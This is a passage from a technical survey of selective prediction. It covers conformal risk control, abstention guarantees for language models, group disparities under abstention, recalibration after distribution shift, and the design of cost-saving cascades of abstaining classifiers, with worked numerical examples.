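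2. **Quantile.** Choose the share α of questions on which the set may miss the correct option. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call its value q.
3. **Prediction set.** For a new question, include every option whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A question whose options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 gets a set of two options, and a question with an option at 0.95 gets a set containing only that option.

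The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the correct option. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are badly calibrated, although the sets then become large. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but last year's questions and this year's are not if the subject matter has changed.

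### Set coverage, joint error and selective risk

Three promises that sound alike limit different shares:

| Promise | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|
| Set coverage | Inputs whose set omits the right answer, as a share of all inputs |
| Joint error | Inputs that receive a wrong answer, as a share of all inputs |
| Selective risk | Wrong answers, as a share of the answers given |

A 5% limit on joint error allows a selective risk of up to 10% at 50% coverage. If the model answers 500 of 1,000 inputs and gets 50 wrong, its errors make up 5% of all inputs but 10% of the answers. At 20% coverage, the same limit allows a selective risk of up to 25%. A user who sees only the answers therefore needs to know which rate the limit applies to.

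A developer can turn prediction sets into an abstaining model by answering only when the set contains a single option. Such an answer is wrong only if the set omits the right option, so a 10% limit on omissions also limits joint error to 10%. Selective risk can still be much higher. If 200 of 1,000 questions have a single-option set, as many as 100 of those 200 answers could be wrong, which is a selective risk of 50%.

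Joint error is easier to limit than selective risk because a stricter threshold can never raise it. Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos and colleagues, relies on this. The operator picks the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong answers plus one is at most the limit times n + 1, where n is the size of the whole calibration set. With 999 examples and a 5% limit, that allows 49 wrong answers. Selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter, and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the standard theorem therefore doesn't apply to it directly.

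### Limiting the errors among a language model's answers

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) adapts the binomial approach to selective risk in language models. The method, CIC, requires only an uncertainty score and a rule for marking answers right or wrong. For each threshold on a preset list, CIC computes an upper bound on the selective risk, using δ divided by the number of thresholds. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, CIC reports that the limit is unattainable.

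Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound than the binomial one, adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. This bound is much looser when errors are rare. For 300 answers without an error, it is 7.1% at 95% confidence, while the binomial bound is 0.99%.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They used semantic entropy as the score and randomly split the data into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table gives average results, in per cent, for two of the models on CommonsenseQA with the binomial bound. When they answered every question, Llama got 27.1% wrong and Vicuna 34.7%.

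| Limit | Llama 3.1 8B: selective risk | Coverage | Vicuna 13B: selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 39.1 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 60.8 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 19.0 | 87.4 | 18.5 | 64.6 |

Vicuna's 5.5% is above the 5% limit but doesn't contradict the theorem. CIC found a threshold for Vicuna in only 14 of the 100 splits, and a split with no threshold counts as a success under the theorem. When a model can rarely meet a limit, the few thresholds that pass probably do so by luck. An operator who gets a threshold after several failed attempts should therefore trust it less than the stated confidence suggests.

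The experiments also departed from the theorem by testing every observed score at the full δ, which Dong and Shinnou described as fixed-sequence testing. That procedure avoids the correction only if the developer tests thresholds in a preset order, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first failure. Their published algorithm continues after failures and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes. They also don't report how often individual splits exceeded the limit. Llama averaged 9.0% at the 10% limit, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the results follow a bell curve, about one split in ten went over, partly because of chance in the test half.

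On TriviaQA, a program marked an answer correct if it was similar enough to the reference answer. The guarantee therefore limits how often the program would mark an answer wrong, which may differ from how often the answer is false.

### Averages over calibration sets

The binomial method guarantees that at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, will give a threshold whose risk is within the limit. Conformal methods usually guarantee an average over all calibration sets and future inputs, so thresholds with risk below the limit can offset others with risk above it. An operator uses only one threshold, and its risk may exceed the limit even when the average does not.

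*LEC* (2025) claims to keep selective risk within a limit on average. It takes the most permissive threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most the limit times the number of accepted answers. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found an exact counterexample to the guarantee as stated, in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. With 25 calibration examples and a limit of 20%, the rule gives an average selective risk of 20.8%. Each additional correct answer accepted as the threshold loosens makes the condition easier to meet, so the rule can pick a threshold that passes only because of a lucky run of correct answers.

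Wang and colleagues' corrected method first uses separate labels to certify a strict threshold that keeps risk below the limit by some margin. It then loosens the threshold to admit a limited number of additional calibration examples, few enough that the margin would absorb the errors even if every added answer were wrong. This makes the method very cautious. With a 20% limit on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B answered 77.5% of questions with a selective risk of only 7.8%. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.4%, compared with 34.7% under the original rule.

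The usual high-probability tests gave higher coverage than the corrected method in 51 of 60 comparisons. Their guarantee also applies to the particular threshold in use, so they look like the better choice for most operators.

### Groups with more errors than the average

Even a guarantee for one threshold limits only the error rate across all accepted answers, so the rate for a particular group can exceed the limit. Suppose a model answers 900 inputs from one group and gets 2% wrong, and answers 100 from another and gets 25% wrong. Its selective risk is 4.3%, which meets a 5% limit.

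Abstention can widen such differences. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which classifiers tend to rely on misleading cues. One contains chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

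On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or fell. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-lowest group's from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the lowest group's accuracy fell because the models were more likely to be wrong about this group when they were more confident.

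Jones and colleagues explain this with the distribution of confidence, counted as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. Suppose this distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group where the mean is 1, the model is right 84% of the time, and abstaining whenever confidence is below 1 raises accuracy on the remaining answers to 96%. In a group where the mean is −0.5, the model is right only 31% of the time, and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 18%. For bell curves and some similar distributions, abstaining helps a group if the model is right more than half the time on that group and harms it otherwise.

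This suggests improving the classifier before adding a threshold. When Jones and colleagues trained models to do similarly well across groups, abstention raised accuracy for every group. The training required each example's group label, which developers often lack.

Later work looked at which groups get answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can add to existing disparities. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured coverage by group for three models that match images with text. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds, and a threshold meant to give 80% coverage. With the logit gap as the score, coverage for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. They also prove that coverage is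 equal for all groups at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership.

Using the largest logit alone as the score reduced the difference on Waterbirds to between 4 and 6 points, but raised overall selective risk by about 2 points. On NICO++, a set of everyday objects photographed in six contexts, it raised selective risk in the worst context by 5 to 7 points. A random score would also give equal coverage, so Sahoo and colleagues compared each score with a logit gap mixed with random noise. On NICO++, the largest logit was no better than this mixture for one of the three models.

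An operator who knows each input's group can set a separate threshold for each group, but every group then needs enough labels. With a 10% limit, 95% confidence and a correction for five groups, each group needs at least 44 accepted answers without an error. Salem and colleagues set thresholds by question difficulty, and a question rejected by its group's threshold could still be accepted if it passed a common one. For Qwen3-4B, this cut coverage from 85% to 48% and selective risk from 7.0% to 1.8%. That risk is far below the 10% limit, so many of the extra abstentions were probably unnecessary. Groups defined in advance can also hide differences among their members. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for checking only broad groups and notes that abstaining on low confidence particularly affects small subgroups.

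### What a change in the inputs does to a fixed threshold

The error rate can exceed the limit when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model performs as well as before on every kind of input. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. Selective risk exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded the limit in any trial.

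They defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's uncertainty instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials. Deliberately altered inputs also break the assumption behind the guarantee that errors stay below the limit. A cascade changes the mix of inputs by design, so the second model's threshold needs to be calibrated on the inputs that the first model passes on.

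A change in the model's instructions can do more damage than a change in the questions. Salem and colleagues kept Qwen3-4B's threshold but switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Prompt and threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, original threshold | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| Reasoning prompt, original threshold | 67.4% | 20.3% |
| Reasoning prompt, new threshold | 36.0% | 6.7% |

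The model abstained more often after the switch, but its answers were wrong nearly three times as often. A third prompt, in formal academic language, barely changed either rate.

### What the abstention rate can reveal

An operator can track the abstention rate without labels. If a model normally answers 87% of inputs, it will usually answer between about 85% and 89% of a batch of 1,000. A drop to 67% is therefore clear evidence that the scores have changed, and the operator can see it long before anyone has checked enough answers to measure the error rate.

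The abstention rate can't show whether the answers have become less accurate. More abstentions may mean that the inputs are harder and the threshold is working, or that the scores no longer mean what they did during calibration, as with the reasoning prompt. Fewer abstentions may mean easier inputs.

The error rate can rise while the abstention rate stays steady. After an election brings in a new prime minister, for example, a language model may keep naming the previous one just as confidently. The questions, scores and coverage stay the same, but the answers are wrong. To detect this, the operator has to check a random sample of accepted answers, because the errors won't appear among the abstentions that people often review anyway.

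### What recalibration requires

Recalibration means setting the threshold again with labelled examples from the new conditions. The original guarantee covers only the setup that the operator calibrated, so the operator needs a new calibration set whenever the model version, the prompt or the source of questions changes. The operator has to draw this set at random from the inputs the system now receives, including those it abstains on.

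Salem and colleagues measured how many labels this takes when Llama 3.1 8B moves from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to ARC, with a 10% limit. The old threshold gave 29% coverage. New labels gave the following coverage:

| New labels | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

With 25 labels no threshold can pass, because a model with a true error rate of 10% has a 7% chance of answering all 25 questions correctly, which is more than the permitted 5%. Adding the old labels to the new ones didn't help once there were 100 new labels. With 500 new labels, the combined set gave only 42% coverage. Mixing two sources also undermines the assumption that the calibration examples resemble future inputs.

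Each recalibration carries its own risk of failure. An operator who sets a new threshold every month at 95% confidence should allow for about one in twenty thresholds being too permissive.

Recalibration also can't fix a score that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, such as Doku's count of past film ratings once users' tastes had changed. The operator then needs a different score or a better model. Salem and colleagues found no usable threshold for TriviaQA under a 10% error limit, even with 500 labels from TriviaQA itself.

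## Building a cascade from a pool of abstaining models

A developer with several abstaining models has to decide which ones to use, in what order and with what thresholds. Early cascades left less to decide. The best known is the face detector that Viola and Jones presented in 2001, which searches a photograph one small region at a time. Each stage uses features that take more computation than those of the stage before. *IDK Cascades* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2017) points out that the early stages of such detectors could only discard a region, and only the last stage could report a detection.

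This saves computation because most regions of a photograph contain no face, and an early stage can discard them quickly. A real face has to pass through every stage. Passing on an empty region only wastes computation, but no later stage can recover a face that an earlier one has discarded. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the detector finds only about 90% of all faces.

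When every stage can return any category, any input can leave the cascade early, so the saving no longer depends on one category being common. But every stage can then make every kind of error, and its confidence score has to be reliable for all the categories.

### Streeter's greedy algorithm

Streeter devised an algorithm that builds such a cascade automatically. It needs a pool of trained models with confidence scores, the cost of running each one, a calibration set of labelled examples, and a reference model whose accuracy the cascade should match. It then works as follows:

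1. For each model, find the lowest threshold at which its answers to the remaining examples are at least as accurate as the reference model's answers to the same examples.
2. Count how many of the remaining examples each model would answer at that threshold, and divide by the cost of running the model once.
3. Make the model with the highest ratio the next stage.
4. Remove the examples it answers, and repeat with the others until none remain.

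The accuracy requirement is relative to a reference model because a fixed requirement, such as 80%, could become impossible to meet if every model gets the last few examples wrong. The reference model always meets the relative requirement, so the algorithm can always finish. Each stage is at least as accurate as the reference model on the examples it answers, so the whole cascade is too, at least on the examples used to build it. A developer can also relax the requirement to, say, 99% of the reference model's accuracy.

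Suppose there are 1,000 examples and three models. Model A costs 1 unit per run and can answer 220 examples. Model B costs 4 units and can answer 800, including all of A's. Model C costs 10 units and can answer everything. The ratios are 220, 200 and 100, so A becomes the first stage. Of the 780 examples left, B can answer 580, or 145 per unit of cost, against 78 for C. B therefore comes next, and C answers the last 200. The total cost is

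1,000 × 1 + 780 × 4 + 200 × 10 = 6,120 units,

compared with 10,000 for running C on everything.

This is a good cascade but not the best one. Without A it would have used 6,000 units, because running A on every example takes 1,000 units and saves only 880 units of running B. The algorithm chooses one stage at a time and does not check whether a later stage would have answered the same examples.

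### Why the cost stays within four times the minimum

Streeter proved that such mistakes can never make the cascade cost more than four times as much as the best cascade built from models that meet the accuracy requirement at every step. This bound applies to cost on the examples used to build the cascades.

Suppose n examples remain at some step, and the best available ratio is r examples per unit of cost. No cascade can answer these examples at a better rate than r, because a sequence of models can't do better than its best member. Once the best possible cascade has spent n/(2r) on each example, it has answered at most half of them, so at least half cost it n/(2r) or more each.

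When the greedy cascade runs a stage on n examples and the stage answers r of them, the cost is n/r per answered example. We can draw the greedy cascade's total cost as a row of bars, one per example, with height n/r and the examples answered last on the left. We can draw the best cascade's costs as a second row, also with one bar per example, from highest to lowest. If we halve the first drawing in both height and width, it fits under the second. Its area is then a quarter of the greedy cost, so the greedy cost is at most four times the best.

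Guaranteeing any factor smaller than 4 is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large pool, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This is true even if all the models use the same amount of compute and accuracy doesn't matter. Streeter showed this by translating a known hard problem, min-sum set cover, into the problem of building a cascade. In min-sum set cover, the goal is to order overlapping sets so that their items are covered as early as possible on average. Each item becomes an input, and each set becomes a model that answers exactly those inputs. The overlaps make the problem hard because the number of new inputs a model can answer depends on all the models before it.

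Both results describe the worst case. With only a few models and fixed thresholds, a developer can calculate the cost of every possible order.

### A cascade of five image classifiers

Streeter applied the algorithm to 16 MobileNets, a family of small image classifiers designed for phones, with the most accurate one as the reference model. The algorithm used 25,000 ImageNet images to build the cascade below, and the results come from another 25,000. The confidence score is the logit gap, which had also worked well in Streeter's experiment with Inception-v3.

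| Stage | Multiplications per image (millions) | Images received | Images answered | Accuracy of answers | Logit gap required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 100% | 40% | 88% | 1.98 |
| 2 | 77 | 60% | 16% | 73% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 162 | 44% | 18% | 62% | 1.23 |
| 4 | 150 | 26% | 7% | 45% | 1.24 |
| 5 | 569 | 19% | 19% | 45% | None |

Multiplying each stage's cost by the share of images it receives gives the average:

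49 + 0.60 × 77 + 0.44 × 162 + 0.26 × 150 + 0.19 × 569 ≈ 314 million multiplications.

Running the last model on every image would take 569 million, so the cascade saves 45% of the computation. Much of the saving comes from the first stage, which answers 40% of the images with less than a tenth of the computation the last model would use. The models that use the least computation also need the largest logit gap to answer.

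Fewer than half of the fourth stage's answers are right. The algorithm allows this because the reference model does no better on those images. Thresholds set this way preserve the reference model's accuracy, but they don't make the answers reliable. The fifth stage has to answer all the images on which the earlier stages abstained.

If the cascade abstained instead of using the fifth stage, its coverage would fall to 81%. Accuracy among its answers would rise from about 70% to 75.5%, and the average computation would drop to about 205 million multiplications. Out of every 100 images, this would remove about 10 wrong answers and 9 right ones. Abstaining is worthwhile under Chow's rule if an abstention is less than about 55% as bad as an error. The developer could also keep the fifth stage and give it a threshold, which would recover some of the right answers but use more computation.

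A developer who needs reliable answers should change the accuracy requirement as well. The algorithm could require each stage to reach a fixed accuracy, such as 95%, on the examples it answers, and stop when no model can do so. Streeter avoided fixed requirements because there are examples that every model gets wrong, but in a cascade that may abstain, those examples should go to the fallback. The developer would still need to correct for searching over many thresholds at every stage.

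The pool can include compressed copies of the same model. Streeter made 368 models out of 23 by storing their parameters with between 1 and 16 bits per parameter. Cascades of these models read up to six times less data from memory, with no loss of accuracy. A developer with only one model can therefore build a cascade by using compressed copies of it as the early stages.

### IDK cascades

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the name "IDK cascade" (for "I don't know"), began by comparing six image classifiers. The newest ones needed about ten times as much computation as the oldest, but all six classified the same 48% or so of ImageNet images correctly, so the extra computation did not improve accuracy on those images.

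Wang and colleagues took a fast model and an accurate model as given and looked for the best rule for passing images from the fast model to the accurate one. Two of their methods use a threshold, one on the highest class probability and the other on entropy. Each method tries 100 thresholds and keeps the one that passes on the fewest images while the cascade still reaches a chosen accuracy.

Their third method trains a small add-on classifier to make the decision. For each training example, it minimises

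(1 − h) · e₁ + h · e₂ + λ(c₁ + h · c₂),

where h is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the add-on favours passing the image on. The errors e₁ and e₂ are 1 if the fast or the accurate model is wrong and 0 otherwise, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the two models, and λ is the price of computation. Passing an image on reduces the expected loss only if the second model lowers the chance of an error by more than λc₂. In the main version, however, the add-on sees only the fast model's entropy. Its rule is then still a threshold on entropy, and the training merely chooses where to put it.

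With this method, a cascade of ResNet-50 and the much deeper ResNet-152 matched the accuracy of ResNet-152 with 37% less computation. A rule that perfectly identified ResNet-50's errors would have saved only a little more. Wang and colleagues also trained add-ons only to predict whether the fast model was right, without accounting for computation. Those cascades passed fewer images to the slower model but did not reach the required accuracy.

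A person can also be the last stage. Wang and colleagues tested this on driving videos, with a model that predicted whether a car would go forward, stop, or turn left or right. The model alone was right 84.5% of the time, and they assumed the person was always right.

| Accuracy of the cascade | Share of decisions passed to the person |
|---|---|
| 95.1% | 29% |
| 99.1% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 81% |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% doubled the person's work. At 99.9%, the model was deciding only about one case in five.

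### The best order for independent models

Cars and robots have to classify what their sensors detect within a limited time, so researchers in real-time computing have studied how to order the stages. Baruah, Burns and Wu (2021), in *Optimal Synthesis of IDK-Cascades*, describe each model by its running time t and the probability a that it answers. They assume that its answers are good enough to accept and that whether one model answers is independent of whether the others do. The average time of a cascade is then

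t₁ + (1 − a₁)t₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)t₃ + …

The best order is from the lowest t/a to the highest, ending at the first model that always answers. Two neighbouring stages take t₁ + (1 − a₁)t₂ on average with model 1 first, and t₂ + (1 − a₂)t₁ with model 2 first. Putting model 1 first is at least as fast exactly when t₁/a₁ ≤ t₂/a₂, so swapping neighbouring models that are in the wrong order never makes the cascade slower.

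Here is one of their examples:

| Model | Time t | Probability of answering a | t/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6 | 0.75 | 8 |
| X | 5 | 0.60 | 8.33 |
| Y | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Z | 3 | 0.20 | 15 |

The best cascade is W, X, Y, with an average time of 6 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 10 = 8.25, compared with 10 for Y alone. It leaves out Z, the fastest model, because Z abstains too often to save as much time as it takes. Ordering the models by speed would have put Z first.

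Streeter's algorithm would choose the same order, since the model with the lowest t/a gives the most answers per unit of cost. When the models are independent, each one answers the same share of the remaining inputs no matter which models ran before it, so the greedy choice is exactly optimal. The greedy choice failed in the example with models A, B and C because B could answer everything that A could.

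### Hard deadlines

A cascade shortens the average running time but lengthens the longest, because an input that reaches the last stage must first go through all the others. If the system must always answer by a deadline D, the worst-case running times of all the stages must add up to no more than D.

In another example by Baruah and colleagues, three models take 2, 4 and 6 units of time and answer with probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 1. A cascade of all three takes 5.12 units on average but can take up to 12. A deadline of 10 leaves time for only one of the first two models before the last one. Starting with the 2-unit model takes 5.6 units on average and starting with the 4-unit model takes 5.2, so the slower model is the better choice.

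For longer lists, Baruah and colleagues put the models in order of t/a and work backwards from the last. Let E(D, k) be the lowest average time with a deadline of D when only model k and those after it are available. Then

E(D, k) = min{ E(D, k + 1), tₖ + (1 − aₖ) · E(D − tₖ, k + 1) }.

The first option skips model k, and the second runs it, using tₖ of the available time. The computation grows with the number of models times the number of time units before the deadline, which is small for most practical systems. A simpler method goes down the list and adds every model that still leaves enough time to run the last one, but Baruah and colleagues show that the resulting cascade can be slower than the best one by an arbitrarily large factor.

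### Models that abstain on the same inputs

Independence is a poor assumption for models that classify the same image. Baruah, Burns and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to dependent pairs of models, and Abdelzaher, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Scheduling IDK classifiers with arbitrary dependences*, removed the assumption altogether. They ran four ResNets on 50,000 ImageNet images, with each network's threshold set so that 95% of its answers were right. All four networks abstained together on 31.8% of the images, compared with the 5.4% expected if they were independent.

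Models that use different sensors are closer to independent. Abdelzaher and colleagues also tested four classifiers that identified vehicles from ground vibrations, sound or video. All four abstained on 3.1% of the inputs, compared with the 1.3% expected if they had been independent.

The search for the best cascade starts by recording which models answer each labelled example. It then computes, for every possible set of models, the share of examples that at least one of them answers. Each new stage adds an average time equal to its own running time multiplied by the share of examples that the earlier stages left unanswered. That share depends on which models have already run but not on their order, so the search only has to compare sets of models instead of every possible sequence. With 20 models there are about a million sets, and the calculation takes less than 20 minutes on a laptop.

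For the ResNets, Abdelzaher and colleagues added a hypothetical last classifier that always answers and takes one second. The best cascade ran ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 before it and took 405.39 milliseconds on average. Assuming independence gives a slightly different order with an actual average of 405.44 milliseconds, so the assumption barely affected the design. But the average predicted under that assumption was only 111 milliseconds, so a developer who relied on it would have planned for about a quarter of the computing time the cascade needs.

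The same data show how a deadline limits the cascade. Times are in milliseconds.

| Models before the last classifier | Longest time | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,023 | 589 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,049 | 492 |
| ResNet-34, ResNet-50 | 1,087 | 446 |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-34 | 1,110 | 427 |
| All four | 1,235 | 405 |

A single early stage gives most of the benefit. For the longest times in the table, Abdelzaher and colleagues used the time that each ResNet stayed within on 95% of its runs, so these are not strict limits. A safety-critical system would need a more conservative figure.

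A cascade that may abstain doesn't need a last classifier that always answers, and the developer can set a minimum coverage instead. With nine vehicle classifiers to choose from, the best cascade covered 95.7% of inputs in an average of 10.9 milliseconds, and another covered 98.1% in 11.7. Covering every input took an average of 89.8 milliseconds, nearly eight times as long as covering 98.1%, because the remaining inputs needed a classifier that Abdelzaher and colleagues assumed would take five seconds.

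These coverage figures are estimates from labelled examples and can be too high on new data. When Abdelzaher and colleagues ran four of the ResNet cascades on 10,000 images from another collection, coverage was 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points lower than predicted.

### Thresholds that fail inside the cascade

Another problem is that they chose each threshold by running the model on all the examples, not just those that the earlier stages would pass on. Suppose the second model alone would answer 600 of 1,000 inputs with 30 errors, which is 95% accuracy. If the first model has already answered 400 of those 600, and only 5 of the second model's errors were on those 400, the second model now gives 200 answers with 25 errors, so its accuracy drops to 87.5% at the same threshold.

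In *Accuracy-Aware IDK Cascades for Real-Time Object Classification at the Edge*, Ratul, Guo and Yang (2026) give this explanation for why some cascades were less accurate overall than the targets for their individual stages. The same problem undermines a calculation by Abdelzaher and colleagues, who multiply 95% accuracy per model by 95% coverage and conclude that the cascade answers at least 90% of inputs correctly. Streeter's algorithm avoids the problem because it sets each threshold on the examples that earlier stages left unanswered.

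### Wrong estimates and faulty models

All these methods depend on estimates of how often each model answers, and the estimates can be wrong. In *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades*, Baruah, Burns and Davis (2023) construct cascades that are fast when the estimates are accurate and whose average time grows only within set bounds when the estimates are wrong.

A faulty model is a more serious problem than a wrong estimate, because an ordinary cascade accepts the first answer it gets. Earlier work produced cascades that still classify correctly by a deadline when some models are faulty, as long as the faults stay within an assumed limit. Baruah and Burns (2025), in *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Classification with IDK Classifiers*, argue that a fixed order is too restrictive for such cascades. Their schemes lower the average time by choosing the next model at run time,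 based on which earlier models succeeded.

Streeter had considered similar flexibility for ordinary cascades, in which the next model depends on the previous one's confidence. An image for which the first model's confidence is slightly low could go to a medium-sized model, and one for which it is very low could go straight to the largest. The factor of 4 still holds for this version, but Streeter could not prove in general that this version comes equally close to the best flexible cascade.

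### Measurements on a small computer

Ratul and colleagues measured cascades on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles. They processed the 10,000 test images of Tiny ImageNet one at a time. The percentage after each cascade is the accuracy that each stage except the last had to reach on the answers it gave during calibration.

| Model or cascade | Accuracy | Average time (ms) |
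|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 59.6% | 1.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 72.0% | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet | 79.2% | 17.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.6% | 45.4 |
| Cascade, 91% | 83.1% | 17.6 |
| Cascade, 93% | 85.1% | 20.7 |
| Cascade, 96% | 88.0% | 26.8 |
| Cascade, 98% | 89.4% | 33.1 |

The slowest cascade nearly matched the Swin Transformer in 27% less time. The fastest cascade is perhaps more useful, since it took about as long as EfficientNet and was four percentage points more accurate. A developer with a limit of 18 milliseconds per image would do better with that cascade than with any single model in the table.

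A cascade that is fast on average can still have long delays. Ratul and colleagues note that successive frames from a car's camera tend to resemble each other, so difficult images may arrive one after another and all need the slowest model.

Running some of the stages at the same time shortens these delays. Ratul and Yang, in *Fast and Accurate Classification with Parallel IDK Classifier Cascades*, run two short cascades side by side on the same type of computer and accept the first confident answer from either. With a 98% target, the Swin Transformer alone took 66.5 milliseconds in this set-up, a sequential cascade of four models took 52.7 on average, and the parallel version took 37.5. The sequential and parallel versions were almost equally accurate, at 89.5% and 89.6%, against 90.3% for the Swin Transformer. The time is measured only up to the first accepted answer, and the other cascade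 still finishes the work it has started, so the result shows a shorter wait but not a saving in computation or energy.

Ratul and Yang also adjust the thresholds for the cascade as a whole. They start from thresholds that meet the accuracy target for each model separately, then lower them one at a time as long as the cascade's accuracy on labelled examples stays within a set tolerance. Lowering the thresholds lets more images leave at an early stage.

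### When a cascade saves nothing

Adding a fast model in front of a slow one changes the average cost to

t₁/t₂ + (1 − a₁)

times the cost of the slow model alone. The fast model therefore has to answer a larger share of inputs than its own cost as a share of the slow model's. A model that costs 40% as much as the next one must answer more than 40% of what it receives.

Two of the experiments above include stages that fail this test. Wang and colleagues built cascades for CIFAR-10 from a compact network and ResNet-18, which needs only about twice as much computation as the compact network. Ratul and colleagues report how many images each stage answered in a cascade that ended with EfficientNet and the Swin Transformer. The table shows the results of the formula for both experiments. The calculation for EfficientNet includes only the images that reached that stage.

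| Fast model and setting | Share it must answer | Share it answered | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact network, 95.2% accuracy, probability threshold | 46% | 33% | +13% |
| Compact network, 95.2% accuracy, cost-aware training | 46% | 51% | −5% |
| Compact network, 94.9% accuracy, probability threshold | 46% | 70% | −24% |
| EfficientNet, 98% target | 39% | 26% | +13% |
| EfficientNet, 95% target | 39% | 39% | +1% |
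| EfficientNet, 92% target | 39% | 48% | −9% |

The saving depends a lot on how much accuracy the developer requires. On CIFAR-10, giving up 0.3 percentage points of accuracy raised the saving from at most 5% to 24%. EfficientNet was worth including at the 92% target but not at 98%, where it abstained on nearly three quarters of the images it received. Ratul and Yang's measurements support this calculation. At the 98% target, their sequential cascade averaged 58.7 milliseconds with EfficientNet and 52.7 without it, and was slightly more accurate without it.

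A third model often adds little for the same reason. When Wang and colleagues put AlexNet, ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 in front of their best pair, the average computation went up each time. A weak model mostly answers images that ResNet-50 would have answered anyway, so the extra stage saves runs of ResNet-50 but rarely runs of ResNet-152. A developer should therefore test a cascade with each stage removed before deploying it.

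## When to answer, pass the input on or abstain

Most of the cascades described so far pass an input on whenever the current model's confidence is low. Low confidence means the current answer may be wrong, but passing the input on helps only if the next model is more likely to be right.

### The best rule for two models

For a given input, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the first and the second model's answers are right. Let an error cost 1, and let c be the extra cost of running the second model, in the same units. If the first model answers, the expected cost is 1 − p₁. If it passes the input on, the expected cost is 1 − p₂ + c. Passing on is therefore cheaper when

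p₂ − p₁ > c.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that no other rule has a lower average cost. The cost of running the first model doesn't appear in the rule because the cascade always runs that model. If the cascade may also abstain at a cost of d, it should choose whichever of the three actions has the lowest cost. The table shows one input for each outcome, with c = 0.05 and d = 0.30.

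| Input | p₁ | p₂ | Cost of answering | Cost of passing on | Cost of abstaining | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 | Answer |
| B | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 | Pass on |
| C | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.30 | Abstain |

The first model should pass B to the second model but not C, even though it is far less confident on C. Any confidence threshold that sends B to the second model also sends C. Even if abstaining were not allowed, the first model should answer C, because using the second model adds a penalty of 0.05 and lowers the chance of an error by only 0.02.

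A wrong choice between answering an input and passing it on loses the difference between p₂ − p₁ and c. Answering B loses 0.14, while passing on C loses only 0.03. An operator who can't put a value on computation, but knows what share of inputs the second model can handle, should pass on the inputs with the largest p₂ − p₁.

But p₂ is unknown when a cascade has to decide. Running the second model to find out would use the computation the cascade is meant to save.

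### When a confidence threshold is good enough

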